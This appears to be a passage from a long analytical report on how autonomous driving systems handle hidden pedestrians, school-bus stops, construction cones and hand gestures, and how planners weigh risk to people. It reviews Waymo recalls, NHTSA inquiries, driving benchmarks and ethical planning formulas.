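The guarantee assumes that the sensors detect everything in their line of sight and that hidden road users obey the traffic rules. The second assumption is reasonable for vehicles at junctions, which are the paper's main subject. The paper lists three Waymo crashes from 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a truck or an SUV had blocked the view, and in one of these the car hit a cyclist. But a nine-year-old who runs across the road in the middle of a block may not behave as the guarantee assumes. If the designers allow for a running child at every gap, the car has to crawl again.

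A usable rule therefore needs an estimate of how likely a child is to run out. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) estimates the risk by simulation. In each of many trials, the car starts at a given position and speed, drives normally until a pedestrian becomes visible, and then brakes as hard as it can. The share of trials without a collision is the estimated probability of safety. That share depends on how often pedestrians appear in the simulation, so somebody has to supply a realistic frequency.

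A small calculation shows how much the figure matters. Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars of length *L*, and each second of delay has a cost *w*. With probability *q* a child runs out, and the expected harm is then *hv*², so that it grows with the square of the speed. The total cost is

*wL*/*v* + *qhv*²,

which is lowest when *v*³ = *wL*/(2*qh*). If a child becomes eight times as likely to run out, the best speed halves. The real relation between speed and harm is more complicated, so the cube root is only a guide. But without *q* there is no way to choose a speed between crawling everywhere and ignoring the blind spot.

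Outside a school, a child is surely far more than eight times as likely to run out at 8:30 on a Friday morning as at eleven at night. The lidar measurements of the parked cars could be the same at both times. A driver can infer the difference from knowing what schools are for, when they open and why cars are queuing there. A ball rolling out of a gap also sharply raises *q* for that gap over the next few seconds.

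### Teaching a model to slow for a blocked view

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained driving models for almost exactly this situation. They rebuilt real street scenes as 3D simulations, inserted a vehicle that blocked the view, and had an adult or child walk out from behind it. Each scenario had a control with the same street and vehicle but no pedestrian. A rule-based expert supplied the demonstrations, slowing before the blocking vehicle in both versions and then braking to a stop only if someone emerged.

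After five rounds of training, the share of test scenarios without a predicted collision rose from 26 to 58 per cent for one vision-language-action model, AutoVLA, and from 39 to 77 per cent for another, ReCogDrive. Neither braked unnecessarily in more than 1.3 per cent of the controls. On a full-sized car, ReCogDrive passed safely in one run out of five before training and four out of five after, though five runs are too few to estimate the size of the improvement with much confidence.

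Training without the controls raised the collision-free share to 94 per cent because the models braked indiscriminately, not because they had become better at anticipating pedestrians. A benchmark containing only hidden pedestrians would have ranked this as the best result.

With the controls included, both models learned to slow before they reached the blocking vehicle, but they still braked only weakly once the pedestrian appeared. The Waymo car, by contrast, braked hard when it detected the girl but may not have slowed for the queue. On the assumptions used above, she also appeared later than any pedestrian in these tests, about 0.8 seconds before the car would have reached her without braking, compared with 1.1 to 2 seconds in the tests.

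The controls show that a trained model can distinguish an empty road from one with a pedestrian in it, but not that it can estimate *q*, because the expert apparently slows for any vehicle that blocks the view, whether it is beside a school or a warehouse. Testing for *q* would need a pair of scenes with the same van and no visible pedestrian, one beside a school at drop-off time and the other beside a closed factory. The model should approach the van more slowly in the school scene.

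### Naming the hidden hazard

A vision-language model might supply the missing knowledge, since it was trained on a great deal of text about schools and balls. Researchers can also prompt it to predict what will happen. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PotentialRiskQA, a test of such predictions with 523 driving scenarios. For each scenario, experts marked when a precursor appeared, when the hazard itself became visible, and when the collision or near-collision occurred. The largest group, with 153 scenarios, involves road users hidden in blind spots.

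The median time from precursor to visible hazard was 1.63 seconds. At 17 mph a car covers about 12 metres in that time, and it can stop in about 6 metres. A driver who acts on the cue can therefore often stop before the hazard comes into view.

The models received five frames from a two-second window that ended before the hazard became visible. They had to describe the scene, identify the precursor, name the hidden risk and propose an action. A typical good answer is that the car ahead has braked for no obvious reason, that an obstacle may be in front of it, and that the driver should slow down and keep to the lane.

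Liu and colleagues tested seven models before and after training on such examples. The risk cognition score measures how well the named hazard and its explanation agree with the experts' account. Weakly correct answers get 0.33, mostly correct answers 0.67 and fully correct answers 1.

| | Untrained models | Trained models | Increase in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk cognition | 0.22 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.45 | 0.09 |
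| Action | 0.27 to 0.60 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.38 |

After training, the models usually proposed a good action but still gave a poor account of the danger. The gap is clearest for blind spots at crossings and junctions. There, the risk score of one trained model fell from 0.41 to 0.29 while its action score rose from 0.56 to 0.75. (These two comparisons include scenarios from the training set.)

The most likely explanation is that one action suits many hazards. "Slow down and keep lane" is sensible whether the truck hides a child, a cyclist or a fallen crate, so a model can learn to give that command without identifying the hazard. Some of the increase comes from learning to phrase commands so that a driving system can carry them out. For one model, the score for such phrasing rose from 0.49 to 0.89, though its safety score also rose, from 0.42 to 0.75.

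Every scenario in PotentialRiskQA contains a hazard. The scoring takes some account of unnecessary braking, but the models never face a scene where no hazard follows the cue, such as a car braking for a red light or a plastic bag blowing out where the ball might have rolled. Luo and colleagues' experience without controls suggests that this can be misleading. General caution is still useful, since a driver who slows for the wrong reason may still avoid the crash. Liu and colleagues also found that trained models improved a separate planner's scores for both safety and progress on ordinary driving data, so the training doesn't seem merely to make a car more cautious.

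The scores are fairly rough. The test set has only about 80 scenarios, and for several models the increase in risk cognition is within the margin of error. An AI model, Qwen-VL-max, judged the answers. It had the experts' account of each event for comparison, but it belongs to the same family as three of the tested models. All seven tested models are small, with one to eight billion parameters, and larger models may be much better at naming the hazard.

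A larger model would also need to be fast. On a data-centre processor, the full chain of reasoning took 1.49 seconds for a four-billion-parameter model and 2.35 seconds for an eight-billion-parameter one. In more than half of the scenarios, the slower model's answer would come after the hazard was in view, even if the model started reasoning the moment the cue appeared. Delay matters less for contextual risk, because the distance from which a school at drop-off time can be recognised is much greater than the distance between a brake light and the obstacle behind it.

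*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 still images of roads in Bangladesh. Annotators judged that 445 of the images contained a major hazard and 55 did not, so always answering yes would be right for 89.0 per cent of them. Three open vision-language models, without extra training, were right about whether a hazard was present in 88.0 to 89.2 per cent of images.

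The models did far worse at predicting when the danger would arise. The annotators classed 404 of the hazards as latent, meaning that they might develop later, and 41 as immediate. The best model was right about timing in 12.4 per cent of images and the worst in 1.6 per cent. Answering "latent" every time would have scored 81 per cent. The worst model classed the danger in every scene as either immediate or both immediate and latent, including the 55 scenes that the annotators considered free of any major hazard.

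As in PotentialRiskQA, the models often recommended slowing down or preparing to brake, but seldom recommended the more specific actions a scene called for, such as watching a blind spot or not overtaking. One model, InternVL3-8B, recognised none of the 58 most severe hazards.

The labels are partly a matter of judgement, since four undergraduates made them from single frames, which don't show motion, and only one person labelled each image before review. Still, disagreement among annotators is unlikely to explain scores so far below what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Another limitation is that the models were small, and the researchers compressed two of them to fit the available hardware.

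## Roles and signals: school buses, crossing guards and hand gestures

The law requires drivers who approach a school bus with its red lights flashing to stop, and to stay stopped, whether or not they can see a child. They don't have to work out for themselves that a child may step out in front of the bus. But they have to know the rule already, because they can't infer it from how the bus looks.

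### Concepts that exist by convention

Some concepts apply to things because of rules or conventions, not because of what the things are like. An example is the stop arm, the hinged sign that swings out from the side of an American school bus. If every state repealed its school-bus law, the arm would look the same, but drivers would no longer have to stop for it. A crossing guard's authority and the meaning of a raised palm also depend on rules or conventions. "Person" is different, because a woman at the kerb would be a person whatever the law said.

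Once a driving system recognises a person, it has the most important fact about them, which is that it must not hit them, but recognising a stop sign is not enough to determine the right response. As Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something quite different from one on a post. All three can be red octagons that read "STOP", but drivers respond to them differently. At a post, a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear. At a bus, the driver waits until the arm folds away, and at a crossing, until the guard lets traffic through.

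The rule also varies by state. According to Education Week (2026), every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but the states differ over four-lane roads and roads with medians. Passing a bus could therefore be legal in one state and illegal on an identical road in another.

A crossing guard's authority to stop traffic depends more on the role than on the clothes. A guard has it while on duty but not while walking home in the same yellow vest, and a cyclist in such a vest doesn't have it at all. The public datasets do little to train a detector to make these distinctions, since the benchmarks described earlier don't score traffic officers as a separate class.

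Learning conventions from human drivers is also difficult, because conventions concern what drivers should do, and many drivers don't do it. Education Week cites an estimate of 42 million illegal passes of school buses a year, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a 2025 survey's estimate of 39.3 million. A network that only imitated such driving could learn how often people pass stopped buses, but it couldn't learn that they shouldn't.

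### Atlanta, Austin and the fix of November 2025

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. The bus's lights were flashing, and its stop arm and crossing control arm were out. The crossing control arm is a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper for the driver to see them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

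NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of this incident, and more cases soon emerged. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and 11 November (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 in the first months of the school year. In one, a student was reportedly still crossing the road when the car moved off (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). None of the incidents led to a collision.

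The Austin district asked Waymo to suspend its service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when its buses were running. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*) whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but kept its cars on the road, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

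Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for a defect it considered already fixed, having updated the cars' software in stages between 5 and 17 November. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the defect to a conflict between two parts of the software. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

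On this account, the car put the bus in a suitable category, "priority vehicle", but drew the wrong consequence from it. Getting out of a bus's way is helpful when the bus is trying to pull out, but dangerous when it has stopped to let children cross. In Brandom's terms, the system had the circumstances of application right and the consequences wrong. The car could have had a perfect recognition score and still had this fault. The update gave staying put for flashing lights or a stop arm priority over not blocking other vehicles.

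At least one of the Atlanta incidents probably had a cause other than the August release. Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with that release and dates the first known case to 22 September, but the Atlanta count starts in May.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

Violations continued after the update. Education Week reported that on 19 December a Waymo car in Austin drove through an opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross the street to a waiting bus. The incident on 12 January is the best documented, because the bus had several cameras and the NTSB has published a reconstruction.

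At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no divider. The weather was clear and the light was good. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop.

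Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

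So the automated driving system did better than any of those five drivers until a sixth person, in Michigan, gave it a wrong answer. The system was still partly at fault, because it needed help with a bus whose lights and arms were clearly visible in daylight, and it accepted the answer when it could have rejected it. The question was also badly designed. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

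The delay in communicating with Michigan did no harm because the car had already stopped. The important question is how much weight the system should have given to one human's answer. Suppose that wrongly passing a bus is on average 50 times as bad as waiting for no reason, as in the earlier example of slowing for a possible child. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 2 per cent. If it put that chance at 50 per cent before asking, it should accept a "No" only from an agent who is wrong less than about once in 50 answers. If it started at 90 per cent, the agent would have to be wrong less than once in 450. The car's actual confidence isn't public, but it stopped unprompted, which suggests that its confidence was not low.

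Reordering the system's priorities could not have prevented this failure, because the doubt was about whether the signals were on. Waymo seems to have recognised a problem of that kind. It told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the school district to collect data on the buses' light patterns (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating other cases in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

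### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that every affected car had the new software. In a response quoted by The Straits Times, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

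Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, so the update did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced their rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and roughly nine months of school followed it. With equal driving each month, most incidents would fall in the later period even if the monthly rate had dropped by three-quarters. The fleet also grew. Comparing incident rates before and after the update would settle the question, but NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

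Waymo's statement about citations is encouraging but limited, because a car gets a citation only if someone catches it. Koopman explains that most of the early reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching. The period since March also included the summer holiday. But if Austin's cameras kept running, several months of term without a citation there would be real evidence of improvement.

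Waymo's recall report gives the number of cars as 3,067, but NHTSA's query covers 2,895. The reason for the difference is uncertain. Waymo may have retired some of the older cars in the meantime, but dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives 2,895 as the number updated by November 2025, which contradicts Waymo's figure for the same update. The difference has little bearing on whether the fix worked.

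### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". But Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo's record on school buses is "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers'. Neither gave a calculation, and their claims cover partly different periods, since Peña was talking about the updated software and Koopman about the whole record up to early 2026.

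A crude calculation gives Waymo a lower rate of school bus violations per mile than human drivers, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, or some 28 million miles between mid-August and late November. The 25 incidents reported in Austin and Atlanta come to 0.9 per million miles. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 42 million violations come to about 13 per million miles. The human figure is an estimate for every school bus in the country, whereas the Waymo figure divides the cases that two school districts happened to record by the mileage from all of Waymo's cities, so the true Waymo rate could be many times higher.

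Counting violations per stopped bus would be much fairer than counting them per mile. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the figure this requires, the number of times each Waymo car has encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked what criteria the system or a remote agent uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

Even if human drivers and Waymo's cars had equal violation rates, they would improve differently. Koopman reports that only 2 per cent of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend. Waymo's cars all share the same software faults, and a ticket changes nothing until engineers find the cause. They can then correct the whole fleet within days. Koopman complains that Waymo had twice announced a fix without solving the problem, and that a human with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

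Some precautions don't require the car to interpret a school bus. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during school hours, or used the online apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from the buses.

### Cones and closed lanes

Traffic cones also work by convention. A car can fit between two of them, and the lane beyond may be clear for hundreds of metres, but drivers stay out because the cones mean the lane is closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

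Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault, in which a reasonable aim also overrode a rule that should have come first. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software in June to improve how the cars recognise construction zones and respond to emergency vehicles inside them. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

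In November 2026 several Waymo cars entered another freeway construction closure in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Drivers normally overtake slow vehicles, but police were driving these ones to close the road, and a planner that represents only the vehicles' size, position and speed cannot take that into account.

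### Hand gestures

An officer can also close a road with a hand gesture. Research on pedestrian intention is mostly about what a person is about to do, but a gesture to a driver shows what the person wants the driver to do. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, call the first self-intention and the second cross-intention. They cite a finding that pedestrians communicate explicitly in only 2.7 per cent of road crossings. A car can therefore drive for a long time without having to read a gesture, but when an officer is directing traffic against a green light, the gesture overrides the signal.

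Bossen and colleagues filmed one actor making eight gestures, such as "stop", "reverse", "follow" and hailing a ride, in clips of one to four seconds. The actor was easy to detect, standing against a white wall one or two metres from the camera. Three vision-language models, all small enough to run on a single graphics card, sorted the gestures into nine classes. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 for a baseline built on descriptions by licensed drivers. The fairly low human score suggests that some gestures were ambiguous even to people.

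In an informal trial before the experiment, the team also showed GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, a picture of a little girl walking in front of a car with her arms at her sides. The model described her as raising an arm and waving or pointing. A car that acted on such a description could treat a child crossing the road as if she were giving it instructions.

These results don't show whether the models failed to see the gestures or failed to work out what followed from them. Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026), in *SafeGesture*, scored the two separately. They paired 100 photographs of each of six gestures, including an open palm, a fist and a thumbs-up, with eight short descriptions of where the person was. One described a lane of a road with moving vehicles, and others described a hospital bedside or a living room. For each of the 4,800 combinations, a model had to name the gesture and choose one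 of five responses: stop at once, slow down or pay more attention, get help, do nothing, or check with a human.

GPT-4o named 98.4 per cent of the gestures correctly but chose the right response in only 53.3 per cent of cases. The table compares it with Qwen2.5-VL, the next-best model at naming gestures, and with three rules that use no model.

| Method | Information used | Right response |
|---|---|---|
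| Always "slow down or pay more attention" | none | 35.4% |
| Commonest right answer for each setting | setting | 58.3% |
| Commonest right answer for each gesture | gesture | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | photograph and setting | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | photograph and setting | 53.3% |

A rule that doesn't use the photograph therefore beats every model tested. When Kim and colleagues also told the models in words which gesture the person was making, scores rose by at most 3.2 percentage points, so failure to recognise gestures was not the main problem. GPT-4o recognised the gesture but failed to intervene when it should have in 20.4 per cent of all cases, and recognised it but intervened needlessly in 2.9 per cent.

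The comparison slightly favors the rules, because they were built from the answer key, which the models never had. On a measure that gives each of the five responses equal weight, GPT-4o scored 52.6 and the rule based on setting scored 37.3. The answers are also debatable. Kim and colleagues chose one for each of the 48 pairs of gesture and setting, by consensus within a small academic group. In the original comparison, GPT-4o trailed the rule by five percentage points, which is equivalent to between two and three of those 48 answers, so a different panel could have reversed the order. Kim and colleagues accept that people could disagree about the road scene with a car waiting at a crosswalk, because a photograph can't show whether the car is about to pull away.

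The models are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and the other four were small open models. Their scores are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would perform, especially because their main weakness was reasoning, which has improved a great deal since then. The benchmark's photographs and answers are public, so anyone can repeat the test on a current model.

Even a higher score would not show whether a model takes account of the person's role, which gives a traffic gesture its authority. Kim and colleagues deliberately left that role out of their descriptions, and Bossen and colleagues used a single actor with no official standing. Neither experiment tests whether a model would obey a crossing guard's raised palm but not treat the same gesture as an instruction when someone is greeting a friend. Sound might help to separate such cases. *Looking and Listening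 Inside and Outside* (Greer, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that cars listen for cues such as shouts and traffic directors' whistles, which can show that a gesture is an instruction to drivers.

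## Moral salience: how a person can matter to a driving system

Something is morally salient when it stands out as a thing whose harm matters and must affect what one does. Children at a crossing would matter in this way even if no law gave the crossing guard her authority. *Mistakes We Make* (2002), a philosophy dissertation, divides moral judgement into recognition, deliberation and decision, and places the perception of moral salience in recognition. A driver who knows every rule about right of way but mistakes a man lying in the road for a roll of carpet has failed before any deliberation begins.

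Engineers could test a driving system for something similar by changing what would be harmed while keeping the chance of a collision the same. Suppose a wheeled rubbish bin on a slope is as likely to roll into the road as the child beside it is to run into the road. A car that only avoids collisions would leave the same gap for both. If the system also takes the harm to the child into account, the car will leave more room for the child than for the bin. Here, a person "matters" to a driving system only in the sense that harm to that person affects how it drives, as well as the chance of a collision.

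A person can matter to a driving system without the system ranking lives or having feelings. Harm to a child can affect how a car drives even if it counts no more than the same harm to an adult. Some philosophers hold that only a being that cares can exercise judgement, but a planner can give weight to an injury whether or not they are right.

### Costs, rules and examples

The most direct way to make people matter to a driving system is to add a penalty for the risk of hurting someone to its planner. The planner compares many possible paths and speeds, adds up the penalties for each, and picks the option with the lowest total. Delay and rough braking also carry penalties.

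Another way is to impose hard rules, such as a minimum distance from cyclists or a duty to yield at crosswalks. The planner then discards any path that breaks a rule, however much time it would save. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) associates costs with utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results, and rules with deontology, which holds that some actions are wrong whatever they achieve. Rules make a car predictable and are fairly easy to check, but someone has to write them and decide which comes first when two conflict, and this can go badly, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows.

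Philosophers disagree about whether people need rules even to notice what matters. Generalists think they do, but particularists such as Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu disagree. If Tsu is right, no list of rules will cover everything that matters on a street, though a list might still be good enough for driving.

Engineers can also train a network on human driving. Most people slow down near children, so a network that imitates them will tend to slow down too, without anyone writing a penalty or a rule. But it will also copy their faults, such as passing stopped school buses or, in an example from *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, ignoring the speed limit. It is also hard to tell from such data whether a driver slowed down out of care or habit, because the recording doesn't include the reason.

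### A street with and without children

A simple cost function weighs delay against harm, as the one for a row of parked cars did:

cost = time lost + *p* × *S*,

where *p* is the probability of hitting someone and *S* is the average severity of the result. To add them up, the designers need a common unit. If it is seconds, a severity of 200 million means that they would accept a one-second delay on 200 million trips to prevent one such collision.

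Suppose a car must drive 100 metres along a street at one of four speeds. The probabilities and severities below are invented. With children on the pavement, a collision is ten times as likely at every speed, because children run out more often. Its average severity is 50% higher, assuming that the same impact does more damage to a small body. Every death counts equally, whoever dies.

| Speed | Time lost, seconds | Adults only: collisions per billion trips | Adults only: severity, million seconds | Adults only: total cost | With children: collisions per billion trips | With children: severity, million seconds | With children: total cost |
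|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0 | 10 | 200 | 2.0 | 100 | 300 | 30.0 |
| 20 mph | 2.2 | 5 | 100 | 2.7 | 50 | 150 | 9.7 |
| 15 mph | 6.0 | 2 | 50 | 6.1 | 20 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 10 mph | 13.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 13.4 | 5 | 30 | 13.6 |

The optimal speed is 25 mph when only adults are present and 15 mph when children are. The higher probability alone is enough to produce this result, because 15 mph would still be slightly better than 20 mph if children were no more fragile than adults.

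Someone who does think a child's life is worth more could multiply the severities in the children's columns by two, but the best speed would still be 15 mph. Driving at 10 mph would be better only if the multiplier exceeded about 5.5. The weight given to injuries relative to seconds has a larger effect. If the designers cut every severity to a tenth, 20 and 25 mph would be almost equally good on the street with children, and 15 mph would be too slow.

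If they set the severities to zero, the best speed would be 25 mph on both streets, however accurately the car predicted what the children would do. Better prediction changes *p*, but *p* affects the driving only when *S* is above zero.

### Choosing whom to hit

Public discussion of the ethics of driverless cars has mostly been about a different question, namely who should be harmed when a crash is unavoidable. The best-known study is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by a team led by Edmond Awad, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors to a website chose which of two crash outcomes they preferred, one if the car swerved and the other if it stayed on course. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were young or elderly. About 2.3 million people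 judged nearly 40 million scenarios, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

Respondents favoured sparing the young over the old. This was among the three strongest preferences worldwide, along with sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer, according to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018). The preference for sparing the young was weaker in an "eastern" cluster that included many Asian countries.

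The survey's format may have produced part of this result. Respondents shown a child and an old man had to pick one and could not answer that age shouldn't count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the original format had produced the apparent wish for unequal treatment.

A German ethics commission had already rejected such preferences as a basis for programming. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), gave the transport minister 20 rules from a panel that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

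Slowing down for children distinguishes people by age, but it doesn't conflict with rule 9, which covers only unavoidable accidents. Rule 5 covers what happens earlier, and requires cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The commission also thought that programming to reduce the number of victims could be justified if it lowered everyone's risk equally before anyone knew who would be hit, and compared this with compulsory vaccination. Slowing outside a school comes close to that standard, because it sacrifices nobody and lowers the risk to everyone on the pavement, though not by the same amount.

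The conflict returns if the car in the example can no longer stop and will hit either a child or an adult at 20 mph. The severities are 150 million for the child and 100 million for the adult, so a planner that minimises severity will steer towards the adult. Its designers never ranked the two lives, but its decision still depends on age and physical constitution, which the rule forbids.

Designers could avoid this by using the child's higher severity to set the speed, but the same severity figure for everyone in an emergency. Or they could leave age out of severity and use it only in estimating the probability. In the example the car would still drive at 15 mph, so obeying the rule would make the children little less safe.

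### From dilemmas to common sense

Many researchers doubt that dilemmas of this kind help engineers. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that they are too contrived to be useful in practice and should not inform engineering or policy. Gibea and Uszkai set out several objections by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. He objects that the dilemmas stipulate what will happen, whereas a real car can only estimate probabilities. A child alone on the pavement might run out, but that possibility is no reason to drive into other cars. He also objects that the dilemmas treat as purely moral some questions that the law and political agreement have to settle. Himmelreich recommends studying more ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view.

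People who work on automated vehicles also sometimes reject how the choice is framed. Ten experts interviewed for *All things equal* considered obeying the rules paramount. One argued that a car should stay on the road because the pavement is for pedestrians. Another objected that the idea of jaywalking deprives people of their own public space.

The dilemmas are useful in one respect, because they judge a system by what it does. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, keep that feature and change almost everything else. They start from the ordinary driving test, which covers only a small part of driving. Examiners presume that a human who passes will use common sense in the rest. De Freitas and colleagues argue that testers probably should not presume this of automated vehicles, so they need to examine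 common sense directly, as part of testing the rules of the road.

They propose that a car's driving should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" means that the car treats seemingly similar situations alike, and "reasonable" means that its driving does not offend notions of logic or justice. The aims form a rough order of priority. A car might put safety first, the traffic rules second and the flow of traffic third, so it sometimes has to break a rule and judge by how much. For example, it might cross a solid line to give a child on a scooter more room.

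A common-sense test can detect failures that a dilemma can't, since most of the Moral Machine's choices arise only after the car has missed every chance to slow down. The proposal is general, though, and its success depends on how testers choose the situations, because a company could train its cars on any published list. Terms such as "reasonable" also require the examiner to use judgment, as they do when the driver is human.

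### A planner that shares out risk

A car can reduce the total risk on a street and still put most of the remaining risk on the people outside it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that accounts for who bears the risk. It generates many possible paths and, for each path, calculates the risk *R* to each road user. *R* is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go.

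The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A, hit by B, the change is

Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub>/(*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos *α*),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions. A curve fitted to American crash records then turns Δ*v* and the area of impact into a probability of serious injury. If a two-tonne car hits a stationary 75-kilogram adult at 25 mph, the adult's speed changes by 24 mph and the car's by less than 1 mph.

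The harm model deliberately leaves out age. Entering a 25-kilogram child's true mass would raise the calculated change in the child's speed only from 24.1 to 24.7 mph. The planner can therefore treat children differently from adults only through the probability of a collision, and only if its prediction network has learned how children move.

Any path whose risk exceeds a set maximum is ruled out unless no better one exists. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too risky. Among the paths that remain, the planner adds the cost of risk to costs for delay and discomfort. The cost of risk is

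*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>.

*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk across road users, *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, and *J*<sub>M</sub> depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *J*<sub>R</sub> is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, and the *w*s are weights. (The published formula repeats *J*<sub>B</sub> in the last term, but the explanation around it shows that *J*<sub>R</sub> is meant.)

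Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The car's own risk was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was much lower with the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The accident results were weaker evidence that the ethical planner protects others, because there were few accidents and the total harm to people outside the car was about the same as with the selfish planner.

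Equal weights also have an odd consequence. Take one passenger and one pedestrian, with invented risks per million trips, and suppose that the worst possible injury is the same on every path:

| Path | Passenger's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Average | Difference | Average + difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The formula is meant to rank B above A, because B puts the passenger at more risk and the pedestrian at much less. But it also ranks C above B, although C is worse for the passenger and no better for the pedestrian. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, the problem disappears if the weight on equality is at most half the weight on the average. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to public agreement and further research, so their formula doesn't commit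 anyone to choosing C.

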